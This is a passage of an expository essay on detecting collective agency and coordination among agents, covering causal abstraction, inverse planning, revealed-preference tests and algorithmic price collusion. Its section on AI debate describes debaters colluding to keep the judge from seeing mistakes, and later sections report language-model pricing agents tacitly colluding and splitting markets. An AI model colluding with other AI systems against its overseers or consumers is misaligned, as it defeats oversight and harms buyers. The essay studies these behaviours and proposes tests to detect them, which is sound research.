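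This definition counts too many things as agents. Suppose we give the rock a utility function that assigns 5 to every outcome. Every action is then equally good, so lying in the pipe is a best response and the rock counts as an agent. The same utility function would make any object an agent. We can't use it to predict what the object will do, so no behaviour could prove the description wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it follows different rules in at least two situations. The mouse is non-trivial by this definition, but the rock is not, because it does the same thing in every pipe.

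The condition does not require the utility function to explain why the rule changes, so it is weaker than it may appear. For example, a toy mouse might be wired to go left when the ice is slippery and right when it isn't, wherever the cheese is. Its rule changes with the situation, and both rules are best responses under a constant utility function, so the toy qualifies as a non-trivial agent. To exclude it, an observer would also have to require that the utility function make some of the toy's possible actions worse than others.

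### One model that stands in for another

An observer treats a group as one agent by replacing a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of the group. Causal abstraction specifies when this is legitimate.

Suppose two taps fill a bath. A detailed model includes the flow from each tap, and a simple model includes only the total flow. If someone sets the hot tap to 5 litres a minute and the cold tap to 3, we translate this into the simple model as a total flow of 8. Both models then give the same water level after ten minutes, as they would for any other setting, so the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one. It would not be an abstraction if it also had to predict the temperature, because 5 litres of hot water and 3 of cold make a warmer bath than 3 of hot and 5 of cold, but both settings translate into a total of 8.

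A *mechanised abstraction* applies the same requirement to causal games. The observer needs one translation for the values of ordinary variables and another for interventions on mechanisms. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple one must match all of them. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to a possible one in the detailed model.

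In Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest case, two agents have the same utility function. Each chooses 0 or 1, and both receive the utility in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent that made both choices would choose 1 and 1. Two separate agents might do the same or might settle on 0 and 0, because either agent switching alone would lower the utility from 1 to 0. The detailed model has two equilibria and the simple model has one, so the pair is not a collective agent. Pynadath and Tambe would call these agents a team, but they can get stuck in a way that a single agent cannot, like the idle drones beside the crate.

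Identifying agents by their utility functions is therefore risky. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents does this, and it merged a human and a robot assistant with the same utility function into one agent. The researchers regard this as an error and leave the correction to future work.

The result changes under what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first-mover rationality*, where each agent chooses as if the other would see its choice and respond as well as possible. Choosing 0 would then lead to a utility of 1 and choosing 1 to a utility of 2, so both choose 1 and the pair behaves like a single agent. This reasoning is odd for strangers who choose at the same moment, since neither can respond to the other. It is less odd for two copies of one model, or for programs that can read each other's parameters. Jørgensen and colleagues think other notions of rationality may matter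 in both of these cases.

First-mover reasoning can fail. If 0 and 0 were also worth 2, one agent could choose 0 and the other 1, each expecting the other to follow. They would need to break ties the same way, which copies with the same prompt are more likely to do than two different models. So an observer has to know something about how a group's members reason, as well as what they want, before calling the group an agent.

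### The actor and the critic

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Many such programs have two parts. The *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* chooses the action with the highest prediction. In Kenton and colleagues' model of a single decision, the actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's is

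−(actual reward − predicted reward)²,

which is highest when the prediction is right. A critic that cared only about accuracy would be just as content with a low reward as with a high one, provided it had predicted it. Neither part has the actual reward as its goal, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue it.

This puzzle affects safety analysis. One common method assumes that an agent has reason to control something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the agent's utility. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that when this method is applied to an apparently reasonable diagram of the program, with the critic as the only agent, it wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure correctly finds two agents. They suggested that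 a coarser diagram with one agent would also be accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove this.

Their model has two actions and two states of the world. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 20 percent of the time, and action 1 does so 70 percent of the time. State 1 brings a reward 90 percent of the time, and state 0 only 10 percent. An accurate critic predicts a chance of reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

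The simple model leaves out the critic and its predictions. Its single agent acts to maximise the actual reward, so it also picks action 1 before the swap and action 0 after. The two models agree for all probabilities of the states and rewards, and the simple one is a strong mechanised abstraction. Maximising actual reward is therefore a group-level goal that neither part has.

The proof relies on the critic rating both actions correctly, but a critic that minimises its error only on the rewards it observes may not do so. Suppose it correctly rates action 0 at 0.26 but wrongly rates action 1 at 0. The actor keeps choosing action 0, so the mistake about action 1 never adds to the critic's error, and neither part can do better by changing on its own. The pair is not maximising reward, because it receives 0.26 when it could receive 0.66. Designers of real systems prevent this by making the actor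 try other actions from time to time.

The single-agent model also cannot represent an intervention on the critic, even though the group's goal depends on the critic remaining accurate. If someone tampers with the critic so that it overrates action 0, the actor will follow the inflated rating, and an observer who knows only the single-agent model cannot predict this.

### When the parts never adapt

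Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot adapt if none of its parts can (Proposition 16). More precisely, the group is not a non-trivial agent if every part follows a rule that stays the same however the mechanisms around it change, and if the simple model is a strong abstraction that never merges two different inputs to the group's decision.

We need the requirement about inputs because a vague description of them can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. For example, a shop assistant might always offer umbrellas to wet customers and sunglasses to dry ones. If our model records only that a customer came in, she will seem to change her policy whenever the weather changes.

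The proposition could be useful for AI systems, because developers usually keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it. If we count everything in the model's context as its input, every instance of the model follows a fixed rule. But the proposition then applies only to descriptions of the group that preserve every difference between those inputs. An observer of a hundred agents that exchange thousands of messages needs a summary that treats many different messages as the same, and the proposition doesn't apply to such a summary.

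Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps operating as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a program that has finished learning and that program together with its training process. A proof that a group of fixed models is not an agent would therefore not apply to the group together with the training that shapes its next version.

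### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

To show how an observer might measure collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries that vote on how much to pollute. The countries had between 99 and 412 citizens, 1,000 in all. If q is the country's pollution and Q is the world total, each citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q².

The first term is the citizen's benefit from her own country's pollution, the second makes further pollution less attractive, and the third is the harm from pollution worldwide. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The experimenters intervened by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might.

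The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². A country that chooses its best response will pollute

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q.

Suppose all five countries have A = 100, B = 10 and D = 4, which are roughly the totals for equal-sized countries of average citizens. Each country then emits 1.67 units of pollution, for a total of 8.33. If a tax lowers A to 90 in one country, that country cuts its pollution to 1.23, and each of the other four raises its own slightly, to 1.73, because the world total has fallen.

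The experimenters had to infer the countries' utility functions from their pollution. Only the ratios A/B and D/B affect behaviour, since multiplying A, B and D by ten changes nothing. To find D/B for a country, they changed preferences only in the other countries and measured how that country's pollution varied with the world total. They then trained a neural network to convert changes in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others.

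The experimenters compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make it in their interest to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under random dictatorship, one randomly drawn citizen decides for each country. For random dictatorship, the experimenters used the average of d/b among each country's citizens, because the random draws would have biased an estimate of D/B from the countries' pollution. The baseline always predicted the pollution that would have occurred without any intervention. The table gives the mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

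| Way of voting | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was certain in advance, apart from the size of the error. The sum of citizens' utilities of this form has the same form, so each country actually maximises the function that the model assigns to it. That sum is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights. The error of 0.062 therefore comes only from the neural network's imperfect learning.

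The median vote is more informative, because nobody knew beforehand whether a country's choices would fit such a function. If the same citizen were always in the middle, the country would act exactly on her utility function. A tax or a change in foreign pollution can put someone else in the middle, but probably someone with similar preferences, which is why the choices nearly fit. The error of 0.142 comes from both these shifts and the network's imperfect training, and the experiment does not separate the two.

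Random dictatorship is harder to interpret because the same tax can have very different effects depending on who is drawn, and a network that gives one prediction for each tax cannot account for this. The countries can still be rational, since on any single draw each pursues one citizen's goals perfectly, like Pettit's group under a dictator, but a country's goal can change from one draw to the next. An observer who knew who had been drawn could predict the result, and one who did not could still try to predict how often each level of pollution would occur. The definition of abstraction requires matching probabilities, whereas the experimenters measured the distance between one prediction and one outcome.

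### A translation that fits too easily

The low errors are weaker evidence of collective agency than they seem, because the neural network had so much freedom. Take any level of pollution q in a country, any world total Q and any value of D/B. If we set

A/B = 2·(q + (D/B)·Q)

for every country, the simple model reproduces the pollution exactly. The network could use all 1,000 citizens' preferences to compute each country's ratio, so in principle it could fit any voting rule without a random element. It could even fit governments that looked up their pollution levels in an arbitrary table, as long as the same preferences always led to the same entry. The observer would simply ascribe a new taste for pollution to the country each time.

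Researchers who study neural networks have met the same problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* discusses a proof that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the translation between them is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma (2025)* shows that such translations can be learned in practice. As the translations allowed in its experiments became more complex, algorithms could be found even in networks that could not perform the task. Jørgensen and colleagues set no general limits on translating interventions, because they think the right limits depend on the case. They kept D/B fixed in their simulation, but the formula above works for any fixed value.

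A stricter experiment would make each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The ratio would then have to stay the same when preferences changed only abroad. A country with D/B = 0.4 would have to cut its pollution by 0.4 units for every unit the world total rose, and a government with an arbitrary table would almost certainly not do so. The experimenters could also train a second network to predict pollution directly, without treating countries as agents. If it did equally well on new kinds of intervention, treating countries as agents would not have improved the predictions.

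### Whether prediction is enough

Even with a restricted translation, one may object that successful prediction is not enough to make something an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as one group that people might see as a collective agent, but Pettit denies that markets are agents because they have no procedure for making plans.

Suppose four buyers value an umbrella at £10, £8, £6 and £4, and four sellers can each supply one at a cost of £3, £5, £7 and £9. At a price of £6.50, two trades take place. A single agent that wanted the greatest total gain would arrange the same two trades. If the third seller's cost falls to £5, there will be three trades in the market, and the single agent would also arrange three. An observer who changed only costs would conclude that the market is a collective agent that maximises total gain. But if the government then forbids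 prices above £4, only one seller will still sell, whereas an agent maximising total gain would still arrange three trades.

So the test is only as strict as the interventions an observer tries. Trying more of them, especially ones that set the supposed group goal against the members' own interests, can answer part of the objection. The other part is that an agent needs a mind as well as a pattern of behaviour. Predictions cannot settle that, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

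The choice of variables affects the result too. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out what an agent wants, their procedure will treat the causes of that thing as the goal. Without the cheese in the model, the mouse would appear to want to be on the right for its own sake. *Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* adds that the same system can count as an agent in a model with mechanism variables and not in an essentially identical model without them. It proposes measuring goal-directedness on a continuous scale, by how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. For groups, this seems better than a yes or no. The countries with median voting are close to being single agents, and reporting a small error describes them more accurately than classifying them as one agent or not.

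Observers can also look inside AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* first tested how an agent moved towards goals when its environment changed. The experimenters then trained simple programs, called probes, to recover the agent's position, the goal's location and several planned steps from the agent's internal activations. Finding a plan for the whole group in the activations of several agents would be much stronger evidence of a joint goal than behaviour alone. However, that experiment studied single agents, and a group's goal may not appear in any of its members, just as the actor and critic's goal appears in neither part.

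### Tests for language-model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language models that communicate, share a memory or affect the same environment. No one seems to have published such an application yet, and it would face difficulties that the simulation avoided. The models in the paper describe agents that have finished adapting to one another. Agents that are still learning can cycle through strategies without reaching an equilibrium, and the framework does not describe how their strategies change as they learn. Language models also rarely choose perfect best responses, but the framework can allow for this because a rationality relation can include choices that are close to the best.

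One proposed application is AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The method depends on each debater exposing the other's mistakes. If the debaters collude, they may act as a collective agent with some aim other than helping the judge find the truth.

The framework suggests a test for this. Suppose both debaters have made a mistake. A debater gains 10 points for exposing the opponent's mistake, and the opponent loses 10, but if both keep quiet, each receives a bonus of 1. A debater that cares only about its own score will expose the mistake whatever the other does. A pair that acts as one agent to maximise the combined score will keep quiet, because their combined score is 2 if both keep quiet and 0 if both expose.

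Silence alone would not prove collusion, since developers may have trained both models to be polite. The experimenter should therefore replace the bonus with a penalty of 1 point each and tell the debaters about the change. Two merely polite models would probably stay silent, but a pair that maximises its combined score would start to expose mistakes, because silence now lowers that score by 2 points.

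## Inferring a team and its goal from behaviour

Jørgensen and colleagues' test applies to a group the observer has already picked out, but often she doesn't know who belongs together. For example, she may see three drones above a field and want to know whether two of them are working as a pair. A program can answer this by *inverse planning*, which means working out the plan each possible team would follow and comparing these plans with the moves it observes.

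### Three hunters on a grid

Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, built such a program for a game called the stag hunt. Three hunters, A, B and C, move around a grid with two stags and two hares. Hares stay still, and a hunter earns 1 point by stepping onto one. Stags run from nearby hunters, so the hunters have to corner them. To catch a stag, at least two hunters must step onto its square at the same moment, and they split 20 points. The game ends when anyone catches anything. The observer has the rules and sees every move, but isn't told who is cooperating with whom.

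The program first constructs candidate team structures from three kinds of behaviour:

- Under a *base policy*, a hunter ignores the others, for example by moving at random.
- Under *best response*, a hunter does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do.
- Under *joint planning*, each hunter imagines a single "team-agent" that controls every member, finds the plan with the highest total reward, and carries out its own part.

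To combine them, the program predicts what some hunters will do and treats them as a predictable part of the environment while it plans for the rest. It can therefore represent A and B hunting together while C hunts alone, or A acting selfishly while expecting B and C to team up. Three hunters can divide into teams in only five ways, but the number of possible structures is unlimited, because A may have a view about B's view of A, and so on. Shum and colleagues used only structures one level deep in their experiments.

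Each structure H predicts how the hunters will move. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that a hunter can expect under H if it takes action a in situation s. The program assumes that the hunter takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, a)).

If β is zero the hunter moves at random, and if β is very large it almost always picks the best action. The program then applies Bayes' rule:

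P(H | moves) ∝ P(H) · P(first move | H) · P(second move | H) · …

Suppose the observer initially thinks A is equally likely to be planning jointly with B or hunting alone. A can step towards a stag or towards a hare. The step towards the stag is worth 2 points more than the step towards the hare under the joint plan, but 1 point less for a lone hunter. With β = 1, A would step towards the stag with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 as part of a team and 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 alone.

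| A's move | Probability if A and B are a team | Probability if A is alone | Updated chance of a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the stag | 0.88 | 0.27 | 77% |
| Towards the stag again | 0.88 | 0.27 | 91% |
| Onto a hare | 0.007 | 0.73 | 9% |

The third move changes the conclusion because it ends the game just as the team is about to catch its stag. Under the joint plan, this makes the move worse than waiting, by an assumed 5 points in the table. The result also depends on β. An observer who set β to 5 would be 99 percent sure after the first move that there was a team, because she would assume that hunters rarely make mistakes.

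### What the comparison with people measured

Shum and colleagues showed nine such scenes to 37 people in the United States, a few moves at a time. At three points in each scene, the participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating. The correlation between their average ratings and the program's probabilities was 0.90, according to *Theory of Minds*. It was 0.86 when the program used only the most likely structure instead of averaging over all of them. Both the ratings and the probabilities changed when a hunter who had seemed to be helping with a stag went after a hare instead.

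The participants also predicted each hunter's next move. Their predictions correlated at 0.74 with the program's, but at only 0.38 with those of a model in which hunters could respond to one another but not plan jointly. This is good evidence that people think about teams when they predict behaviour. The program was usually more confident than the participants, but in one scene they recognised a team sooner than it did. Shum and colleagues suggest that people expect cooperation from the start, whereas the program gave every structure the same initial probability.

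However, the experiments measured agreement with human judgment, and people can be wrong about who is on a team. Half a stag is worth 10 points, so a selfish hunter that expects B to be at the stag will go there too. The one-level structures exclude this possibility, because a lone hunter in them assumes the others ignore it when they move. If the program had included selfish hunters that rely on one another, it would have had to split the probability it assigned to a team between that explanation and a team.

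These explanations would be easier to tell apart in a scene where one hunter has to give up its own reward for the team to succeed. Suppose C can hold a gate shut so that A and B can corner a stag, but gets no share of it. If C stays at the gate instead of catching a nearby hare, C's own reward doesn't explain its choice. Shum and colleagues propose testing similar scenes, with doors to open and hunters who can block one another. Wang, Evans and colleagues later used inverse planning in *Too many cooks* to help the agents themselves coordinate, since each has to judge whether to join another's task or start a different one.

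### Estimating rewards as well

Shum and colleagues gave their program the value of a stag. An observer who doesn't know what the agents want can use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. With several agents, the best action for each depends on what the others do, so the observer also has to assume something about how their strategies are related, and most methods assume some kind of equilibrium. This problem is also called *inverse game theory*, especially when the aim is to recover a game's payoffs from how people play it.

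An observer can infer little about agents' rewards from a Nash equilibrium. If the couple in the battle of the sexes always go to the opera, they may both prefer opera, or he may prefer football but not want to go alone. Rewards of zero for every outcome also fit, as they would fit any behaviour. *DIML* (2026) calls this reward ambiguity a central theme of the field. It describes how Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) responded by characterising the whole set of rewards that fit the agents' behaviour, instead of picking one.

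Many methods narrow the possibilities by assuming a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always, following the same exponential rule as the hunters. How often the agents make mistakes then helps show how much better one option is than another. If an agent chooses option A 73 percent of the time and option B 27 percent, then β times the difference in their expected rewards is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A is therefore worth about 1 point more than B if β is 1, but only about half a point more if β is 2, which describes a more careful agent. If the agent always chose A, we could infer only that A was better, not by how much.

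*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses this equilibrium to recover payoffs in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It establishes when the data determine the payoffs, provided that the payoffs depend linearly on known features, and gives an algorithm that also works when the data do not fully determine them. The method cannot test whether agents share a goal, because it assumes that their interests are opposed. A method that assumes a common reward cannot test this either, because it will find a shared goal in any data.

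An observer can also aim to infer less than the exact rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function under which an agent would respond to others in approximately the same way as under its true one. That is enough for many predictions, but even this can be impossible when the observer has seen only one fixed pair of strategies. For example, after watching a couple go to the opera together a hundred times, an observer learns nothing more about how much they like football by watching thousands more such evenings. The observer would learn more from one evening when the opera house was closed to one of them.

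### Changing partners and payoffs

If a cook keeps bringing onions to a colleague, he may like carrying onions, or he may care about the colleague, who enjoys making soup. An observer can tell these motives apart by pairing him with someone who doesn't care about soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, agent i's effective reward in a group of n is

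Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ · (average of the other members' r).

Here r is an agent's own, or intrinsic, reward, and λ is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ wants to harm them. An observer who watches only one group cannot fully recover the intrinsic rewards, even if she knows every λ. But she can recover every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if she watches each agent in two different groups, the change of partners alters the agent's surroundings enough, and all the groups play quantal response equilibria. One extra agent is enough to form the groups.

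Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated games with three players. They scaled the errors so that random guessing would have an error of 1. Their best method for estimating altruism had an error of 0.024 when given data from several groups, and 0.352 when given the same amount of data from one group. Regrouping mattered less for another of their methods, which assumed a quantal response equilibrium outright and had an error of 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. Two earlier methods, given data from only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

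They then simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. Given observations of all three pairings, the best method could construct a partner with any chosen level of altruism, including levels no chef had displayed. A chef gained almost as much from working with this partner as from working with one that knew the chefs' true rewards. The error was more than ten times larger when the method was given observations of only one pair.

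All the simulated agents did play quantal response equilibria, so these results don't show how well the methods work on agents that behave differently. Villin and Dimitrakakis also write that such equilibria are unique for given rewards, which is not true of every game. Suppose two agents each get 1 point for choosing the same one of two options, with β = 4. In equilibrium, they may both choose at random, both choose the first option 98 percent of the time, or both choose the second that often. Even an observer who had inferred their rewards perfectly couldn't predict from them which option a new pair would favour.

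Changing the payoffs can separate motives too. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, note that someone who shares a fixed sum equally may be generous or may dislike being ahead, because each pound given away also narrows the gap. They avoided this ambiguity by drawing both players' payoffs at random from 1 to 5. A participant might then choose between 3 for each player and 3 for herself with 5 for the other person. A generous person takes the second option, and someone who only dislikes inequality takes the first. Most participants cared somewhat about a stranger's payoff but gave their own about nine times as much weight.

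### A test that does not guess the utility function

Economists can test whether someone maximises a utility function while assuming only that more is better. Suppose tea costs £1 and coffee £2 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. A shopper buys 2 teas and 4 coffees on Monday and 4 teas and 2 coffees on Tuesday, spending £10 each day. On either day she could have bought the other day's basket for £8, so Monday's choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite, and no such utility function fits both.

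Afriat's theorem (1967) generalises this reasoning. Let xₜ be the basket that the shopper buys on day t at prices pₜ. Her choices fit some utility function if and only if there are positive numbers uₜ and λₜ such that, for every pair of days s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ · (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of day t's basket, and the bracket is how much more day s's basket would have cost on day t. If day s's basket would have cost less than day t's, it must have a lower utility. In the example, Monday's and Tuesday's baskets would each need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist. A computer can check the inequalities quickly and, if they hold, construct a utility function that fits.

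Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2011), in *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behaviour*, developed a test for groups. For goods that members consume separately, a group passes if its purchases can be divided among the members so that each member's share passes Afriat's test. If the group passes, its purchases are Pareto-optimal for some set of members' utility functions.

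The shopper's baskets pass this test if they belong to a household of two. Suppose one member drinks only coffee and has £8 to spend on Monday and £2 on Tuesday, while the other drinks only tea and has £2 on Monday and £8 on Tuesday. Each spends all their money on their favourite drink. The household is Pareto-optimal but does not behave like a single shopper, because the weight it gives each member changes between the two days. If the weights stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, the household would maximise one utility function, so its total purchases would also pass the test for one person.

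The group test is easy to pass when the observer sees only totals. If a group has at least as many members as there are days of data, the observer can assign each day's purchases to a different member. Each member then buys on at most one day, so no member's choices can conflict. An observer of several hundred agents would therefore need to see what individual agents take, because any behaviour would pass the test on totals alone.

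### Radars that may be working together

Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, applied the group test to detect whether radars tracking an aircraft or other target are coordinating. The test treats precise measurements as goods that the radars buy with a shared supply of power, and the target's manoeuvres as prices. The target can measure the radars' total output and part of each radar's own output. Snow and colleagues define coordination as dividing the power Pareto-optimally.

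Snow and colleagues simulated three coordinated radars with different utility functions over ten time steps. The radars passed the test for coordination, as the theorem guarantees. The researchers then generated 100 data sets in which each radar's output was random. The test rejected 95 and wrongly found coordination in the other five.

Random radars are easy to reject, but suppose each radar has its own power budget and selfishly spends it on the measurements it likes best. Each radar then passes Afriat's test on its own, so the group passes too, even if the radars have never exchanged a signal. Like the tea drinker and the coffee drinker, they have no trade left that would help one without hurting another. Pareto-optimality is therefore weak evidence of coordination when every agent cares only about its own share. Stronger evidence would be one radar using less power whenever another used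 more, so that the total stayed at a common limit.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) extended the method to noisy measurements and to groups of drones in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*. They also propose estimating the members' weights, which might reveal who leads the group. Their detector limits the chance of missing a coordinated group, but not the chance of finding coordination where there is none. They define coordination with fixed weights, but the inequalities they check apply to each agent separately and would still hold for the household whose weights changed overnight.

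Measuring how coordinated a group is may be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. *Group consumption with caring individuals*, by Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues, describes a range of models between full cooperation and members who don't care about one another at all, and measures how close a group's purchases come to full cooperation. As with a yes-or-no verdict, though, the cooperation found may have causes other than members caring about one another.

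### Two pricing agents and one price

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each lets an AI agent decide how much to produce. If the agents choose outputs q₁ and q₂, the price is p = 1 − q₁ − q₂. Production costs nothing, so agent 1's profit is p·q₁ and agent 2's is p·q₂. An observer wants to know how much each agent cares about its rival, so she assumes that agent 1 maximises

p·q₁ + k·p·q₂,

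and that agent 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Agent 1 does best when

1 − 2q₁ − (1 + k)·q₂ = 0.

If both agents produce the same amount, each produces 1/(3 + k), and the price is

p = (1 + k)/(3 + k).

| k | Output of each agent | Price | Profit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

The observer can solve the formula for k to get k = (3p − 1)/(1 − p). If she sees a price of 1/2, she concludes that k = 1. Each agent then cares as much about its rival's profit as its own, so both want the highest total profit, and Pynadath and Tambe would call them a team.

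But two completely selfish agents can produce the same price if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each produces 1/4 until the other produces more, then goes back to 1/3 permanently. An agent that breaks this pattern earns the most that round by producing 3/8. The price falls to 3/8, and the agent earns 0.141 instead of 0.125. It earns 0.111 in every later round, so it gains 0.016 once and then loses 0.014 each round. Sticking to 1/4 is worthwhile if the agent values a unit of profit in the next round at 53 percent or more of a unit now.

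Economists call this *tacit collusion*, because the firms keep prices high without an agreement. Each agent would take the whole market if it could do so without retaliation. An observer who estimated k from the price would wrongly infer that the agents care about each other, when they keep prices high to avoid retaliation.

Selfish agents can also arrive at a price of 1/2 without threats. If each agent expects its rival to copy whatever it does, as two instances of one model might, it will choose the q that maximises (1 − 2q)·q, which is 1/4. Each will also produce 1/4 if both wrongly believe that each unit costs 0.25 to produce.

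### From learning algorithms to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, made the possibility of tacit collusion between programs much harder to dismiss. They simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had turned out to be after each combination of recent prices. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would.

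The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to the old level over the following rounds. We would expect this pattern if a threat of punishment kept prices high. Each program's reward was its own profit, so the true value of k was zero. Estimating k from the prices alone, with a model of a single round, would have wrongly indicated concern for the rival.

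Q-learning programs need very long trial and error to settle on such prices, but language models do not. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market and told each to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competing firms would, partly because they worried about a price war. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. For example, agents charged less when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues gave language-model agents several products to sell, and the agents could divide the market so that each dominated a different product.

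It is harder to know k for these agents than for the Q-learning programs. The instruction tells each agent to pursue its own profit, but in training the model may also have acquired a general inclination to cooperate, or learned from business books that price wars are bad for everyone. The agents' written reasoning is also evidence, but it has problems of its own. The effect of the prompt suggests that a value of k estimated under one instruction may not hold under another.

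### Interventions that separate the explanations

All four explanations predict that the price will stay at 1/2, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by watching the two agents for longer and has to change something. She could hide past prices and outputs from the agents, so that neither can detect or punish a rival that produces more. She could also replace agent 1 with a program that always produces 3/8, and tell agent 2 that nothing it does will change this. The table gives the output that each explanation predicts for agent 2, which produced 1/4 before.

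| Why agent 2 produced 1/4 | Agents cannot see the past | Agent 1 always produces 3/8 |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the highest total profit (k = 1) | Stays at 1/4 | Falls to 1/8 |
| It is selfish and fears punishment | Rises to 1/3 | Rises to 5/16 |
| It is selfish and expects agent 1 to copy it | Stays at 1/4 | Rises to 5/16 |
| It is selfish and thinks each unit costs 0.25 | Stays at 1/4 | Falls to 3/16 |

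An agent that wants the highest total profit cuts its output to offset its rival's overproduction, because total profit is highest when the two together produce 1/2. A selfish agent that knows its costs has no reason to cut as much. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of changes across the two interventions, but real agents will not match the fractions exactly, so the experimenter should give more weight to the direction of each change than to its size.

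The experimenter also has to make sure the agents understand what has changed. A language model that has learned to avoid price wars may keep its output low out of habit, even when nobody could retaliate. Agent 2 might take a sudden rise in agent 1's output as a sign that their partnership is over, and retaliate even though it had shared the goal until then. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut has this weakness as a test of motives if the experimenter doesn't already know the agents' rewards. Telling agent 2 that a fixed program has replaced agent 1 would rule out that interpretation, but agent 2 would then lose the partner whose profit it may have cared about. The experimenter would have to add that the program still earns money for the same firm.

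Changing one agent's costs avoids this difficulty, because both agents stay in the market. Suppose agent 1's costs rise to 0.1 per unit and agent 2's stay at zero, and both know this. Two agents that want the highest total profit will shut down agent 1's production and let agent 2 produce 1/2, which leaves agent 1 earning nothing. A selfish agent 1 could earn about 0.07 per round by competing, so it would not accept this unless agent 2 found a way to pay it.

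## Populations of language models that settle on one choice

The pricing agents had profits to protect, but language models can also settle on a common choice when they have no stake in it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of agents two meaningless options and did not reward them for agreeing or tell them to agree. Many groups became unanimous. An observer who saw only the final vote might conclude that the group preferred one option, so she also needs to know how the agents reached it.

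### The majority force

In the study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, each group starts evenly divided between two opinions labeled with letters, such as k and z. At each step, a program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of the others, with the letter each supports. The prompt calls them the agent's friends and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own last answer. The experimenters repeatedly swap the two letters at random so that a preference for one letter can't decide the outcome.

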